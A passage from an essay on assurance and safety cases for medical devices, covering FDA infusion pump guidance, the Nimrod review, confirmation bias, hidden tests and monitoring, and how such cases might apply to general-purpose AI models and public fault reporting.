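The FDA guidance asks a manufacturer to show that it has dealt with four hazards: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injuries such as burns or shocks. It also lists possible causes, including buffer overflows and failures to filter out key bounce, both of which had harmed patients. The case should contain a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. FDA reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with data from pumps already in use, including adverse event reports and recalls, so they can find a weak argument before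 clearance.

*The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a set of slides by an FDA reviewer, quotes an example from the guidance. A firm that finds an "off-by-one" error, in which a program reads the wrong position in a list, should provide evidence that it checked all its lists for the same mistake. This evidence can add to ordinary change control, because a firm that corrected only the one faulty list could still have a complete, signed change record.

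Requests like this could plausibly prevent faults, but researchers have hardly tested whether they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. They found little beyond literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. They work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to underrate it. They also point out that safety cases take time from other safety work, so it is more useful to compare them with the alternatives than with doing nothing.

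A fall in pump recalls after 2014 would not show whether assurance cases helped, because the same guidance also covered testing, alarms, labelling and inspections before clearance. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant known faults in the design files of several pumps and give each file to two groups of reviewers, one with an assurance case and one with the usual documents. They could then count how many faults each group found in the same number of hours. This would measure only how much the cases help reviewers, but it would be much faster than waiting years for recalls.

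### When the case becomes paperwork

The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led a review that called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the review found the case was full of errors, missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

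The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the Nimrod Review as blaming the accident on the use of safety cases, which seems too strong. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care, and the review recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. But the Nimrod example does show that a firm can produce an assurance case as mechanically as any other document.

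In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a reason why this may happen often. People who have to make a safety case, which she defines as an argument for why a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that the lung program is safe would probably begin with its overall sensitivity of 90%, but with make C if asked to show that it is unsafe.

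A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *The Next Accident Awaits* argues that reviewers may have the same bias. The contributor thinks detailed rules based on past accidents would work better than asking regulators to evaluate a new argument for each product. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

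These are good reasons not to trust a safety case just because it reads well, but weaker reasons to prefer ordinary process-based assurance, because the same bias can affect a firm's risk analysis or test plan. Rules based on past accidents also depend on a record of accidents, and the record for machine-learning devices is short and may leave out many of their faults.

Leveson also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries can't support much of a conclusion either way, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any form of regulation.

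Most proposed remedies try to make people look for reasons a system might be unsafe. The Nimrod review suggested the name "Risk Case" to remind authors not to assume safety, and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the review's advice to keep cases succinct, proportionate and light on documents. Hawkins wants developers to pause after adding each level of the argument and look for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a hospital's report that the lung program missed 30 of the last 100 tumours. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

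For example, suppose the hospitals that supplied the 300 test tumours had used an older version of the program to help decide which patients needed a biopsy. Tumours that the old version missed would be less likely to appear in the test set, and the new version probably misses many of the same ones. The count of 270 out of 300 would still be correct, but it would no longer be good evidence for a sensitivity of 90%.

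Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise developers to record every such challenge and how they resolved it. Fu recommends that independent experts review medical device software. They would have less reason than the manufacturer to want the claim to be true. These remedies are sensible but lack evidence. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which can't show whether developers who use the method find more faults. A regulator could start by asking firms how often a challenge had led them to change the design or narrow a claim. If challenges to a long assurance case had never led to either, the case would probably be just paperwork.

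### Clinical studies, hidden tests and monitoring

The strongest evidence in an assurance case for a medical AI device is likely to come from prospective clinical studies, hidden tests and monitoring of the device in use. In a hidden test, an independent body runs the device on cases that the manufacturer has never seen.

Hidden tests are usually much cheaper than prospective studies. Suppose a detector has a true sensitivity of 90%, and its maker wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity is above 85%. This requires about 280 cancer cases, which an independent tester could collect from hospital archives. If 0.5% of people screened had cancer, a prospective study would need about 56,000 people to include that many cases, and researchers would have to follow those with negative results to find the cancers the detector missed.

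| Evidence | Faults it can reveal | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospective clinical study | Confusing screens, doctors relying too much on the device, and poor performance at the study's hospitals | Many patients and often years of follow-up | Small subgroups, later distribution shift and faults in future updates |
| Independent test on hidden data | Unrepresentative training data, wrong labels and misleading cues, if the hidden data do not share them | Collecting cases with reliable diagnoses, and replacing them as they date or leak | How doctors use the results, and faults outside the model, such as showing the wrong patient's scan |
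| Monitoring in use | Distribution shift, faults in updates and unexpected interactions with other products | Finding out the true diagnoses, especially after negative results | Small drops in performance, and any fault until it has already affected patients |

The manufacturer's own test could replace the hidden test only if regulators could be sure that the firm had not tuned its model to the test cases. Hiding the cases protects against such tuning, but letting firms retake the test repeatedly can weaken that protection, because they can learn a little about the cases from each score. Limiting each firm to one or two attempts per version would help.

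A hidden test is a good minimum for any device whose main output is a diagnosis or measurement, because one collection of cases can serve many manufacturers. Prospective studies are most worthwhile where safety depends on how doctors respond to the device, though it is still uncertain whether they reduce recalls. Every device needs some monitoring to catch distribution shift. Manufacturers also need ordinary software tests, including ones that take little effort, such as pairwise testing, to find faults in the code around the model.

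### How far does this apply to general-purpose AI?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also publish safety procedures. These typically explain which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, who will review the results and what safeguards a model must have before release. As with medical devices, these procedures describe how the developer intends to work. Even if the developer follows them exactly, the model may be unsafe because the tests were too easy or missed a danger.

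The National Research Council's advice to make explicit claims applies well to AI. "We test our models thoroughly before release" is hard to prove wrong. A more useful claim would be that a team of ten experts, given 200 hours, could not get a named version of the model to provide working instructions for a particular weapon. Outsiders could repeat that test, and a failure to reproduce the result would be evidence against the claim. The developer would also need good records of which version was tested, because the result may not hold for later versions.

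The comparison is weaker where it depends on a fixed intended use. The lung program's case specifies the patients, scanners and users. A general-purpose model may answer medical questions, write software and draft contracts, so nobody can collect a test set that represents its use. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes a similar problem with autonomous vehicles. Driverless trains, such as those on London's Docklands Light Railway, run in controlled surroundings and have good safety records, whereas self-driving cars face much more varied conditions. The range of situations a general-purpose model may encounter is even less limited.

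Developers can partly get around this by making separate cases for particular uses or harms. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes could define the patients, the kinds of notes and the errors that matter, and test for those. But a case for that use would provide no evidence about the same model prescribing drugs, and a collection of narrow cases would leave out any use that nobody had foreseen.

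General-purpose models also have no public record comparable to the FDA's recall database. A developer can often change a model on its own servers without asking anyone to install an update, so users may never learn that there was a fault. Researchers therefore can't count the faults that developers failed to catch, even as roughly as Wallace and Kuhn did for medical devices, or compare one developer's procedures with another's.

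Developers could begin such a record by publishing a short notice whenever they correct a serious fault after release. The notice would name the affected versions, describe the faulty behaviour and its known effects, and give the dates when the fault appeared, was discovered and was fixed. It should also identify the test that ought to have caught the fault and explain why it didn't, which FDA recall entries seldom do.
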